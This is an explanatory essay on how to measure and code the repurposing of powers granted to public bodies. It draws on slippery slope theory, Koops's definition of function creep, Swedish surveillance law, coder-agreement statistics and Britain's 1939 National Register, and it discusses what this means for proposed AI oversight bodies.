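# Measuring function creep and estimating how often granted powers are repurposed

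## What a rate of repurposed powers would tell us

Legislatures and ministers grant powers to public bodies for stated reasons, such as inspecting kitchens for hygiene or keeping foreign spies out of military supply chains. Officials sometimes later use such a power for something else. Writers on law and technology call this mission creep or function creep, among other names, though the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops reserves "function creep" for a narrower kind of change in data-processing systems. Repurposing is a broader term for any use of a granted power outside its original purpose, whether or not a later law approves the new use.

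Anyone voting on whether to give an agency a power for one purpose needs to know how likely officials are to use it for another, how soon, and how serious the departure would be. People who debate new powers mostly argue from examples. Opponents name agencies that strayed, and supporters name agencies that kept to their task for decades. Both lists can be accurate, but neither shows what share of granted powers are repurposed over a given period.

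### Accepting A, fearing B

Knowing how often granted powers are repurposed would inform the argument that the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) set out in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. He imagined a legislator or voter who thinks decision A is a fairly good idea but fears that it will lead other people to bring about decision B, which she strongly opposes. In his running example, A is gun registration and B is gun confiscation. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which A ends up "materially increasing the probability" that others will bring about B, whether the path is logical or psychological, gradual or sudden.

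For public powers, A is the grant and B is the repurposing, though the fit is a little loose. Volokh wrote about legislatures and courts, where B is a new law or ruling, and said only that much of his analysis might also apply to administrative and executive decisions. An agency can often repurpose a power without a new law by reading the old one more broadly, so B may get much less public notice than a gun ban would.

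Volokh broke the voter's decision into smaller questions: how much she likes A, how much she dislikes B, and how likely A is to lead others to support B. Put together with his definition, they give a rough test. She should support A if

benefit of A > [P(B | A) − P(B | no A)] × harm of B

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A goes ahead, and P(B | no A) is the probability of B if it does not. Say the chance of the feared use is 30% with the new power and 10% without it, because officials might reach the same end by some other route. The grant then adds 20 percentage points, and a B five times as bad as A is good would exactly cancel A's benefit. Debates tend to lose sight of the 10%. A voter who blames the new power for the whole 30% overstates its cost by half.

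Psychologists have used much the same formula. In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) judged the strength of such an argument by the chance of B given A, combined with how bad B would be. They noted that even a small chance can justify avoiding A if B is catastrophic. To test whether people reason this way, they asked sixty psychology students at Cardiff University to rate four arguments each, on subjects ranging from identity cards to voluntary euthanasia. The researchers varied whether the route from A to B looked probable and whether B was very bad or only moderately bad. Both factors affected the ratings, and students found the arguments most convincing where B was likely and very bad, and least convincing where it was neither.

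The students, however, got their probabilities from the scenario. In one version of the euthanasia example, they read that the British Medical Association expected trouble writing clear guidelines for doctors, and in the other, that most hospital patients were unconcerned. A legislator has to find the probability somewhere else. Volokh recognized this difficulty when he wrote that if someone shouts "slippery slope" with no details, listeners will wonder "Why will a slippery slope happen here when it hasn't happened ..."

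Volokh's own remedy was to name the mechanism. He listed six routes from gun registration to confiscation and found only two of them fairly plausible. A register would make confiscation easier because the police would know which houses to search, and it might also supply the legal grounds for searching them. Naming the mechanism improves on the slippery slope metaphor, and the approach is easy to apply to an agency that already has inspectors, files and a list of names. But a plausible mechanism shows only that the later step could happen. Volokh wrote that his analysis "cries out for empirical research", and he suggested, among other projects, case studies of apparent slippery slopes where the feared step never followed. Estimating a rate requires these cases as much as those where it did.

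Little of that work followed, at least in psychology. More than twenty years later, Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, could still point to only a few lines of empirical research on slippery slope thinking. The findings they summarise are about what makes people accept such arguments, not how often their predictions come true.

### Ten licensing offices

An invented example shows what a rate involves. A country plans to create an office to license civilian drones, and the text of the law states that the aim is to prevent collisions with aircraft. The law is a power grant, meaning a law or decision that gives a public body a new ability to collect, compel, permit, forbid or punish. Preventing collisions is the baseline purpose, against which an observer compares later uses. The observer has to take the baseline purpose from a stated source, in this case the text of the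 law. The minister's speech introducing the bill might have given a different one.

The country has created ten licensing offices before, for taxis, explosives, radio transmitters, printing presses and so on. Seven did what their laws described. Of the other three, the taxi office began refusing renewals to drivers who owed income tax, the radio office handed its address list to the army for a recruitment drive, and the printing office stopped licensing printers who worked for the opposition.

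Those ten offices form a reference class, a group of past cases used to make a starting estimate for a new case. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that group, here three in ten. A member of parliament could start from that rate before looking at anything specific to drones.

A critic who knows only the taxi, radio and printing stories can recite them accurately in the debate. But the same three stories would also be available in a country that had created three hundred licensing offices, where the base rate would be 1%. To tell the two countries apart, somebody also has to count the offices whose powers were not repurposed.

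The 30% rate also doesn't show how soon powers are repurposed or how serious the harm is. If the taxi office began repurposing its powers after two years and the printing office after forty, a drone office that the law closes after five years runs a smaller risk than a permanent one. Chasing tax debts through taxi licences is an annoyance to most people, while silencing opposition printers attacks the political system. If only the printing case counts as grave, the rate of grave repurposing is 10%. A supporter could therefore quote 10% and an opponent 30%, and both would be right about the same ten offices.

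The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a real use of this kind of estimate in McKinsey Quarterly. He was on a team writing a curriculum, and he asked a colleague, Seymour, how similar teams had fared. Seymour said that 40% had failed and that completion took seven to ten years. Kahneman conceded that this informal survey fell short of scientific standards, but it gave the team an idea of the odds, which its own plans had not. Dan Lovallo and Kahneman later turned the habit into a procedure, which Collins quotes in *The outside view*. The procedure is to find a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and then place the new project at a suitable point in that distribution. The last step leaves room to judge the drone office safer than the average licensing office, as long as there is a stated reason for doing so.

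Measuring how often powers are repurposed is worthwhile partly because anecdotes can outweigh statistics. Collins also describes an experiment in which people chose between a medical treatment with a known success rate and a control treatment that worked half the time. When the treatment had a 90% success rate, 90% of participants chose it after a favourable anecdote and 39% after an unfavourable one. When it had a 30% success rate, 78% chose it after a favourable anecdote and 7% after an unfavourable one. A vivid account of an abused power may well outweigh a base rate in a legislature too. PsyPost reports a study of more than 57,000 comments in American political forums on Reddit, in which comments with slippery slope reasoning tended to receive more approval from other users. That approval measures how persuasive the comments were, so it is no guide to whether their forecasts were accurate.

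### Why the question arises for AI

People who fear catastrophic misuse of advanced AI, or a loss of control over it, often propose an AI oversight body, meaning a public body with power to inspect, test, license, restrict or fine those who develop or use such systems. The campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator to license the developers of the most capable models. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* would confine that power to four named risks and add protections against political favouritism. Members of Congress have taken up similar ideas. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, and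 Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a broader draft by Senate negotiators.

Critics on both the left and the right fear what officials would later do with such powers. The libertarian Cato Institute expects an agency that vets models to punish companies the government dislikes. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes scenarios in which officials give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while a model from a rival in which the president's family has invested goes on sale. In 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball described how a power could drift without anyone having bad motives, in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. He asked the reader to imagine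 working at a state agency created to police catastrophic AI risks when some other AI crisis breaks out, or seems to. The agency has no authority over the crisis, but powerful politicians want help, its budget may be at risk, and it already has the developers' safety certifications on file.

Events in 2026 made these fears more concrete. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to lift its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The blogger Scott Alexander objected, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, that the designation was meant as a defence against foreign spies. Officials had threatened the company with that authority, which was created in 2018 with the Chinese firm Huawei in mind, and with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argued,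 in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, that if officials would use statutes that never mention AI against an AI company, they would do worse with a statute written for AI.

Patel argues from cases without a rate. He names two statutes, and picks them because of what officials did with them. Unless we know roughly how many other statutes officials could have turned on a disfavoured company, in that year or any other, and how many they left alone, the two cases are compatible with a high rate of repurposing or a very low one. The cases also bear on P(B | no A), the term in Volokh's test that people tend to forget. Officials found ways to put pressure on Anthropic when no AI licensing law existed, which raises the estimate of that probability and so, taken alone, reduces the extra risk that a new law would bring. Patel could fairly answer that a purpose-built law would make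 the pressure easier to apply and to defend in court, which is Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism again, but how much easier is an empirical question.

The think tanks' own recommendations suggest that they accept this point. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the company took them offline. The Cato Institute dislikes formal pre-approval of models, but it judged this improvised process worse in some ways because there was no published standard and no way to appeal. It asked Congress for a statute with clear limits. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Replying to critics of AI regulation in 2026, Rob Wiblin argued more generally that what matters is how a government gets involved and on what terms, and that a single scale from less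 control to more is too crude to capture this.

If he is right, one overall rate will help less than separate rates for powers with and without particular limits, such as an end date or a court's approval. Volokh gives a reason to want separate rates. A society can reject a decision A that most people would welcome because a few swing voters fear it will lead to B. He calls this the slippery slope inefficiency and suggests looking for ways to make B less likely so that people can agree on A. Evidence that a given safeguard had lowered the rate of repurposing elsewhere would be very useful to both sides of the argument over AI.

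### From a worry to a number

The researcher first defines repurposing, since the definition settles which cases count. Patel cites the National Security Agency's bulk collection of American phone records under the Patriot Act of 2001, but the agency's stated aim remained counterterrorism, so the power may have grown while its purpose stayed the same. The researcher then codes each power by reading its history and recording whether its use changed, when, and how seriously, ideally by rules that a second researcher could apply with the same result. Finally, the researcher counts the cases, which requires finding the powers that nobody complained about as well as the notorious ones.

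To turn a count of repurposed powers into a rate, the researcher divides it by a total, such as the number of powers granted or the number of years they were in force and open to misuse. The choice changes the answer. The researcher then chooses a reference class. The drone office could be grouped with all ten licensing offices, or only with those that licensed tools of communication, and the resulting rates may differ sharply. Finally, the researcher applies the rate to the body under debate and adjusts for how that body differs from its predecessors. An AI regulator would have few obvious predecessors, so this adjustment may affect the final estimate more than the counting does.

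## Defining function creep and coding a case

People who warn of function creep have rarely defined it precisely. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term, yet he knew of no earlier paper about the concept itself. He wrote that most authors felt no need to define something so familiar, or at most described it in a few words as a gradual expansion beyond a system's original use. The Collins English Dictionary defines it similarly, but adds that the term applies especially where the wider use might invade someone's privacy.

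A researcher who counted cases on that basis would produce a very long list. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom objected that a lot of innovation and artistic work would qualify, since hackers and artists constantly explore the limits of their tools. Ornithologists, for example, track migrating birds with weather radar, and few people would call that creep. Koops wanted to know why people complain about some expansions and call others innovation.

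### Koops's definition, phrase by phrase

He defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...".

A system's **proper activity** is what it ought to do, which is narrower than what it can do. A digital ethics course page on function creep, which summarises Koops, illustrates this with a hammer, which can crush a skull but has the function of hitting nails. By this standard, a clerk who looks up a former partner in a police database misuses the database without changing its function. The database's function would change if supervisors came to treat such searches as part of the job.

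**Data-processing system** limits the definition to things like DNA databases, camera networks and identity registers.

A change is **imperceptibly transformative** if it looks like more of the same but turns out to be a change in kind. Suppose a city installs cameras that read number plates to charge drivers for entering the centre. The police ask to use the data to find stolen cars, then to find suspects' cars, and then ask to keep every record for two years in case it proves useful. Each request resembles the one before, but by the end the city has a record of where its residents drive, which nobody proposed when the cameras were installed.

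The phrase **therewith contestable** ties the objection to the lack of notice. Residents can complain about the record itself and about never having had a chance to debate it. Koops separates creep from innovation in this way, because creep worries people both for the change itself and because those involved have not sufficiently acknowledged it as a transformation that needs discussion. On this reading, it would be odd to call a movement database creep if a city had announced it, argued about it for a year and voted it through, even if the decision was terrible.

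Koops reached this wording by comparing function creep with older ideas from technology studies, economics, public policy and law. Some of them help explain why requests for the camera data keep coming. Reverse adaptation, a term from the political theorist Langdon Winner, means that people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have, so a police force with cameras starts looking for problems that cameras can solve. The self-augmentation of technology means that technical systems grow by their own momentum, because each advance makes others possible. Policy spillover happens when a measure in one field creates pressure for similar measures in related fields, as when tax officials hear about the plate data and ask for it too. A ratchet effect makes a change easier to introduce than to undo. For example, once detectives rely on two years of records, a proposal to delete them can seem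 to help criminals.

Other related concepts help explain why people fail to notice function creep. Under incrementalism, policymakers move in small steps and compare each step with the last one, so they seldom compare the latest step with the starting point. Koops compares this with disruption, where the break with the past is obvious. He also draws on transformative use, an idea from copyright law, where borrowed material can take on a new character while staying the same material. Similarly, the city can use the same plate numbers to bill drivers or to track them. Slippery slope arguments, which Volokh analyzes, are also related, but people make them before the first step, whereas they usually complain of function creep once the change is under way.

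### What the wording does to a count

Koops's definition is useful for arguing about a change but much harder to use for counting cases, partly because the term "function creep" judges a change as well as describing it. Koops calls the term pejorative. A critic who uses it asserts that an apparently linear change is really a change in kind, and also demands a debate. Two researchers could agree on every fact about the number plates and still disagree about whether the change was transformative. Their counts would then partly measure their own objections, and would be unlikely to include a power that nobody ever complained about.

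Openly legislated changes are also hard to code. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* gives American states' prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases that began as healthcare tools for prescribers, as an example of function creep. According to the paper, the programmes gained connections through national pharmacy boards, state laws then explicitly gave the police access, and detectives in many places now use the databases for criminal investigations. Koops's test is whether people acknowledged the change as transformative. A change written into a statute is hard to call imperceptible, but a legislature can pass a bill in public while describing it as routine. To apply Koops's definition faithfully, a coder would have to read the debates in every state and judge how candid the sponsors were.

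Because the definition covers only data-processing systems, it excludes many powers, including several that an AI oversight body would hold, such as shutdown orders, licence refusals and fines. It also excludes the "supply chain risk" designation that the Pentagon applied to Anthropic. If officials used any of these against a company because they disliked its politics, most people would say they had repurposed the power, but it would not strictly be function creep.

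Many authors use the term more loosely than Koops does, so searching the literature for the phrase won't reliably find cases that fit his definition. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, uses it to mean the unintended use of data for another purpose. She studied the criminal records of 104 New Jersey residents and found incorrect, misleading and unknowable data in the public and private versions. The purpose of the data did change, from processing court cases to selling background reports and risk scores, but the sellers are companies, and this could happen without any public body using its own powers differently. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a technical proposal for an identity system in China, cites Koops when warning that an authority allowed to trace AI agents in serious criminal cases may start tracing them for administrative infractions and civil disputes.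 The proposal counts this as creep even where the law itself expands to allow the tracing.

People also use the phrase in predictions. *An investigation of media reports of digital surveillance within the first year* examined press coverage of surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic and found 264 reports that raised the possibility of function creep. Journalists asked why Moscow planned to keep data from its quarantine app for a year, and critics in India asked when the government would delete the data from its contact-tracing app. These were sensible questions, but the reports can't be counted as 264 cases of function creep, because some of the fears may not have come true and many of the reports may have been about the same few apps.

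Repurposing is therefore a better unit for counting, because it covers every kind of power and a coder can apply it without judging whether a change was transformative or whether anyone minded. The count will include harmless and even welcome changes along with alarming ones, so the coder has to record severity separately. It is still worth asking, as Koops does, whether the officials who made each change admitted at the time that they were making it.

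### Kornweitz, Dedyaev and what Koops could reply

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that function creep is part of how face recognition and similar systems normally work, because designers build them to be repurposed. A system that controls who enters a company's premises can also track attendance or check whether workers are wearing masks. In his view, calling this creep presents a routine event as an exception and implies that somebody had the system's functions under control beforehand.

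Koops could answer that his definition contains no claim about frequency. A change can be completely normal and still pass without the debate it deserved. His remedies, which Kornweitz himself quotes, also suggest that he expects change to recur. Koops wants the people responsible for a system to assess its functioning regularly and discuss possible creep. If creep occurs, they should argue why the change fits what the system ought to do, or take steps to make it more acceptable.

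Kornweitz in effect predicts that nearly every data system will acquire new purposes, but supports this with only a handful of examples. The prediction may well be right. If so, the share of systems that change is of little use to a legislator, who needs to know how soon they change and how serious the changes are.

His other objection is that a use can do harm even if it never happens. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, holds biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE, and local partners in conflict areas help enter it. When the agency announced that the American data firm Palantir would help streamline its logistics, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared for their safety. Palantir has ties to American intelligence, so the Assad government might conclude that the workers were feeding data to the United States. The agency said Palantir had no access to the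 SCOPE data. Kornweitz points out that people were in real danger even though the system's proper activity had not changed.

Koops might reply that this is a different kind of harm and deserves its own name. He could also question where the system ends. Kornweitz concedes in a footnote that someone might infer the characteristics of groups from logistics data alone, and if the "system" includes the logistics, a new partner with a new kind of access looks like a change in its activity. A count of repurposed powers should exclude the case, because no official used anything for a new purpose. The case should still be recorded as a feared use, since a grant that frightens people away from food aid does harm even if the fear is unfounded.

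Kornweitz also thinks that dominant interests usually decide what a system is for. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, forbids the further use of personal data in ways incompatible with the original purpose, but Kornweitz points out that police and intelligence agencies can often override this by appealing to national security. Baselines raise a similar problem. If a statute gives an agency a power "to protect national security", hardly any later use falls outside it. A researcher therefore has to record how broad each baseline was, because powers granted by the vaguest laws will otherwise appear to have the least function creep.

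Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, argues that the concept of function creep misses a type of change because it covers only the expansion of a single function. He argues that welfare systems both support and control people from the outset, and that the balance can shift while the official purpose stays the same. He judges the balance by who bears the burden when the system wrongly flags someone. In Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention programme it falls on the state, whereas in Michigan's MiDAS system, which looked for fraud in unemployment claims, it fell on the claimants, tens of thousands of whom were falsely accused. Dedyaev studied six such state and county systems and concluded that drift towards control was routine and reversal rare. Michigan switched MiDAS on with a single administrative decision, but undoing it took nine years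 and a $20 million settlement, and the system still did not return to a supportive role.

Koops has a good reply to this criticism, because his definition does not mention expansion. It refers to a change in a system's proper activity, and a gradual shift from helping claimants to policing them could easily be one. Dedyaev's criticism applies instead to the short gloss that most authors use and that Koops starts from. It is less clear that MiDAS would meet the rest of Koops's definition, which requires the change to be imperceptible, since a decision to switch on a fraud detector is fairly perceptible.

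The objection is more damaging to a count of repurposing. If the baseline purpose is to administer unemployment insurance, it includes both paying claims and catching fraud, so a coder would record no repurposing in Michigan. Dedyaev's method is worth borrowing because it avoids this problem. Dedyaev codes each system's condition at two or three dates, before and after some episode of pressure, and compares the results.

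### A coding sheet

A coding sheet is a fixed list of questions that a researcher answers for every power, whether or not anyone suspects that officials repurposed it. *Reassembling surveillance creep*, by Bøge and Lauritsen, distinguishes three of the changes the sheet needs to cover: putting existing data to a different use, adding functions to a system, and moving a technology from one sphere of society to another. The agency in charge might put its data to a different use without involving anyone else, but moving a technology to another sphere will normally bring in a new user.

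The Swedish legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi proposed a different breakdown in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), describing the growth of state surveillance along three axes. Depth is how detailed a picture the state obtains of a person. Width is the range of people, groups or subjects it may watch. The third axis is the safeguards against abuse, such as court approval. He says most discussion of function creep is about width, and he wants people to pay more attention to safeguard rollbacks, where a power's purpose stays largely the same while the limits on it weaken. These rollbacks tend to be technical amendments and attract less interest from politicians and the public.

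A sheet that draws on all of this might look as follows.

| Field | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Power | The law or decision, its date, and whether the case is one statute or a family of similar powers |
| Baseline purpose | The purpose at the time of the grant, in the original words, with the source and a note on how broad it is |
| New purpose | None, or a purpose outside the baseline |
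| New user | Any body that gained use of the power or its data |
| New target | Any group of people or firms that the power newly reaches |
| New data link | Any new connection to another body's records |
| Depth, width, safeguards | Whether each one increased, decreased or stayed the same |
| Stage | Feared, proposed, authorised or used |
| Authorisation | By the original law, by a later law, by reinterpretation, or none, and whether officials acknowledged a change of purpose |
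| Severity | 0 (harmless or beneficial) to 3 (loss of liberty, physical danger or harm to political competition) |
| Reversal | None, partial or full, with the date and who brought it about |
| Dates | First new use, any new law, and public discovery |

The coder still needs a rule for deciding from these fields whether a case counts as repurposing. A simple rule is to count a case only if the coder has entered a new purpose and the stage is "used", and to put "authorised" cases in a separate column. New users, targets and data links do not count on their own. For example, if the invented drone office started licensing model aircraft pilots, again to prevent collisions, it would have a new target but the same purpose, so it would not count. If safeguards are weakened but the purpose stays the same, the coder enters a safeguard rollback. A change that involves both a new purpose and weaker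 safeguards counts as repurposing, and the coder notes the weaker safeguards in the safeguards field.

The baseline purpose is the field most open to bias. A researcher who already knows that the radio office gave its address list to the army will tend to read the radio law narrowly. A safer method is to have someone who has not read the later history write down the purpose from the founding documents. If the statute and the minister's speech disagree, the coder can enter both and work out the result under each.

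Severity ratings need worked examples because people differ over what is serious. Refusing to renew the licences of taxi drivers who owe tax is minor for the general public but serious for a driver who loses his living. If coders rate the effect on the people directly concerned, this case would score 2. The scale starts with harmless and beneficial changes because some new uses are plainly good. Kornweitz gives the example of researchers who, in effect, repurposed a hospital risk-scoring algorithm to test for racial bias. They found that it rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients because it used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need.

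### Sweden from 1973 to 2019

For his doctoral thesis on preventive surveillance in Sweden, Naarttijärvi went through official documents from 1945 to 2013 that preceded each new law. His later essay extends the history to 2019. The Swedish case is a good test of the sheet because the sequence of changes is long and some are hard to classify.

Sweden's Terrorist Act of 1973 covered foreigners whom the state believed to belong to a terrorist organisation and wanted to deport, but could not because they would have been in danger in the country of return. The act allowed the authorities to watch these people and, with a court order, to tap their phones. It usually applied to zero to three people a year. Legislators said openly that they were departing from established privacy norms and could accept this only because the group was so small.

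That limit held for more than thirty years. After the murder of the prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the act to Swedish citizens and to foreigners not facing deportation, and in 1988 it declared any further exceptions "out of the question". Another inquiry reached a similar conclusion a year later. These refusals belong on the sheet as failed proposals. They are also unusually good evidence for Koops's definition, since they show what informed people would have thought of the later laws had they been proposed then.

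In 2008, parliament set a new baseline by letting the FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence agency, collect communications from fibre-optic cables crossing the border. After a public backlash, the government promised that this interception would be for foreign threats to national security and would not undermine the rules on police surveillance. The police and the Security Service could receive relevant reports but could not direct the collection.

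The table gives a code for each of the six changes that followed these two baselines. Preventive surveillance counts as one family of powers, beginning in 1973, and signals intelligence counts as another, beginning in 2008.

| Year | Change | Purpose | Users, targets and safeguards | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The Security Service may use preventive surveillance on people not facing deportation | Adds certain other crimes against national security to terrorism | Many more possible targets | Repurposing |
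| 2012 | Law enforcement agencies gain access to past communications metadata, including locations | Extends to crimes that could carry two years or more in prison | New users, who approve their own requests | Repurposing |
| 2013 | The police and the Security Service may direct signals intelligence | Disputed | New users, with a bar on reports about ongoing criminal investigations | Repurposing or safeguard rollback |
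| 2015 | A lower threshold applies to preventive surveillance | Same | Membership of an organisation can count against a person | Safeguard rollback |
| 2019 | Prosecutors, and no longer the agencies themselves, approve access to metadata | Same | Stronger safeguard | Partial reversal |
| 2019 | Signals intelligence reports may continue during a criminal investigation | Same | A ban on using them in the investigation replaces the ban on receiving them | Safeguard rollback |

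Naarttijärvi mostly describes what each law permitted, so the stage for each of the six is "authorised". A researcher would need records of actual surveillance to code any of them as "used".

The 2015 change is an example of a rollback, which a count of repurposing alone would miss. The 2007 law required "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit one of a list of serious crimes. A later evaluation found this hard to meet in practice. Evidence of a future crime is scarce, and where the Security Service did have some, it would usually have to open an ordinary criminal investigation. Legislators therefore changed the test to a "significant risk". If a person's organisation posed such a risk, it was enough that the person might be likely to support its activities. The government had originally presented individual assessment as the feature that distinguished the 2007 law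 from the 1973 one, but the 2015 change brought back the organisational link.

The 2013 change is harder to classify. Naarttijärvi discusses it as a safeguard rollback. On that view, the purpose of signals intelligence was still to learn about threats, and excluding the police was a limit on how the state did so. But if the baseline purpose comes from the government's 2008 promise to separate defence intelligence from law enforcement, letting the police steer collection towards their own interests looks like a new purpose. Both readings are reasonable. Koops's definition is also hard to apply here, because the reform was public and followed a loud national argument, but its details were technical enough for most people to miss.

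The table also depends on treating preventive surveillance as one family. Someone who treats each statute as a separate power would say that the Swedish parliament passed new laws for new purposes in 2007 and 2012, and that nothing in the sequence shows anyone using the 1973 act outside its terms, so the first two rows would be new grants. Depending on how the disputed row is coded, the same six changes contain two or three repurposings if the unit is the family, and zero or one if it is the statute.

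There is a good argument for coding the family of laws rather than the single statute. The government justified the 2007 law by citing the 1973 rules as proof that the new measures had precedent, which according to Naarttijärvi required "some very skillful cherry-picking" from the historical record. The earlier grant seems to have made the later one easier to defend, which is what a legislator fears when she votes for A and worries about B. The change was made openly, but nobody in government acknowledged it as transformative, so it probably meets Koops's definition despite being on the statute book. The argument for the single statute is that it has clear boundaries, whereas a determined researcher can stretch a family to include almost any later law. A study could report results for both the statute and the family.

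A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice led to the 2019 reversal. The ruling, in a case involving the telecoms company Tele2, required a court or an independent authority to approve access to metadata. Sweden assigned these approvals to prosecutors, who are organisationally separate from the police, but Naarttijärvi is unsure whether they are independent enough. The coder can therefore enter a partial reversal after seven years, with a court as the cause.

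Increases in depth are harder to date than changes on the other axes, because they can happen without any change in the law. In the 1960s, metadata surveillance meant a list of the numbers someone had called from a landline. With mobile phones, it came to mean a record of where a person was from minute to minute. Naarttijärvi found that Swedish legislators kept repeating the same assessment of how much it intruded on privacy, almost word for word, for years. The change involved no vote or decision for a coder to record. A coder can instead describe each power at fixed intervals, say every five years, and compare the descriptions, as Dedyaev's method suggests.

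### Agreement between coders

If two people code the same powers separately and reach different verdicts, the resulting rate depends on who did the coding. Researchers therefore have a second person independently code at least a sample of the cases, and measure how well the two coders agree.

The percentage of matching answers is a poor measure, because coders will match fairly often by luck. Two people who each say "no" to nine powers out of ten, at random, will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

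κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the proportion of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "yes" and "no". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two coders classify 100 powers as repurposed or not.

| | Coder B: repurposed | Coder B: not repurposed | Total |
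|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: repurposed** | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| **Coder A: not repurposed** | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 powers, so p_o is 0.80. By chance, both would say "repurposed" in 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 of cases and "not repurposed" in 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875, so p_e is 0.575. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575), or about 0.53. That is moderate agreement by a widely used rule of thumb, though the cut-offs in such rules are arbitrary. For a legislator, it matters more that A would report that 35% of these powers were repurposed and B would report 25%.

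The next step is to find out why the coders differ. Suppose they disagreed on 12 of the 15 powers that only A flagged because they used different baselines. A took the original aims from the statute, while B took them from the minister's speech, which listed more aims, so fewer uses fell outside them. If both now use the statute, B flags those 12 as well, and kappa rises to about 0.83. The coders should then test the clearer rule on a fresh set of powers, since they wrote it with these ones in mind. A high kappa would not show that the statute was the right source, because the coders might have agreed just as well on a rate ten points lower if both had used the speech.

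Disagreements lower kappa more when repurposing is rare. Suppose that in another set of 100 powers, both coders flag 2, each flags 4 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 90. They agree on 92% of cases and report the same rate, 6%, but p_e is 0.8872, so kappa is only about 0.29. The coders agreed on only two of the ten powers that at least one of them flagged, which the matching 6% rates would not reveal.

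Six cases are enough to find unclear rules but far too few to measure agreement, because one judgement about one law can halve kappa. If two coders worked through the six Swedish changes and disagreed only about 2013, one flagging three repurposings and the other two, kappa would be 0.67. If the coder who flagged two also decided that the 2007 law kept to its original purpose of fighting terrorism, kappa would drop to 0.33.

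Each field needs its own agreement figure because coders will probably agree more readily on dates and new users, which they can usually read off a statute, than on new purposes or severity. For severity, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 2 and 3 as smaller than one between 0 and 3. If coders still disagree after a reasonable effort to clarify the rules, as they well might over Sweden in 2013, the researcher can mark the case as disputed and calculate the rate with and without it.

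## Case counts from data retention and identity systems

Some of the most quoted figures on function creep come from surveillance data and identity registers, and the people who compiled them rarely used anything like a coding sheet. Some counted purposes (the reasons officials used a system), while others counted users, such as the agencies with access, or uses, such as individual requests for a record. These counts can change independently. If ten more hospitals consult a vaccination register to see who has had a measles jab, the number of users grows but the purpose stays the same. An immigration officer who starts consulting it to find people who have overstayed their visas adds a new purpose but barely changes the number of users.

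### Britain's wartime register

On 29 September 1939, the British government introduced a National Register and issued identity cards to the people on it. *Identity cards in Britain*, by the historian Jon Agar, lists the three purposes the government declared at the time: co-ordinating national service, protecting national security and running food rationing. Eleven years later, thirty-nine government agencies were using the records.

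Three is a number of purposes and thirty-nine is a number of users, so comparing them doesn't show a thirteenfold expansion. Many of the thirty-nine may have been using the register for its original purposes, such as calling up soldiers or replacing ration books, and a single agency could have added several new purposes.

Agar gives enough examples for a rough count of purposes. Officials came to rely on the register or its cards when people opened Post Office savings accounts, collected parcels or claimed pensions, and the police used them in routine inquiries. Civil servants who reviewed the register's value also mentioned tracing escaped mental patients, and officials were using it to build a central register for the new National Health Service. These examples add six purposes to the original three, or five if the two Post Office uses count as one, for a total of eight or nine. The true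 total could be higher, because Agar gives examples rather than a full list, and one function in the civil servants' review remains censored.

Neither number shows how often anyone used the register for something new. Officials were supposed to make exceptional disclosures only for serious crime or national security, but Agar writes that they often granted requests about lesser matters. He gives no total for the requests, so readers can't calculate the secondary-use share, the fraction of all recorded uses outside the baseline purpose, from his account. A register that clerks used almost entirely for ration books would be much less worrying than one that the police consulted all day, even if both had nine purposes.

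The police use is the best documented because it ended up in court. In 1950, a policeman in north London stopped Clarence Willcock on suspicion of speeding and asked for his identity card. Willcock, a Liberal, refused. He told the magistrates that the law behind the card had expired with the war, but they disagreed. In the appeal, Willcock v Muckle, the judges upheld the decision but gave him an absolute discharge, which meant no punishment. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, complained that the police now routinely demanded cards from motorists, although "this Act was passed for security purposes".

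The court therefore held that the policeman's demand was lawful and also criticised it as a misuse of the Act. A coder can accept both points, since a lawful use can still be repurposing. Goddard mentioned only security, though, so his baseline was narrower than the official one and would make even rationing a departure.

The government abolished the register in 1952. Agar attributes this to the court's criticism combined with the gradual end of rationing, and doubts that the end of rationing would have been enough by itself. The health service was already using the register and could have replaced rationing as the reason for keeping it.

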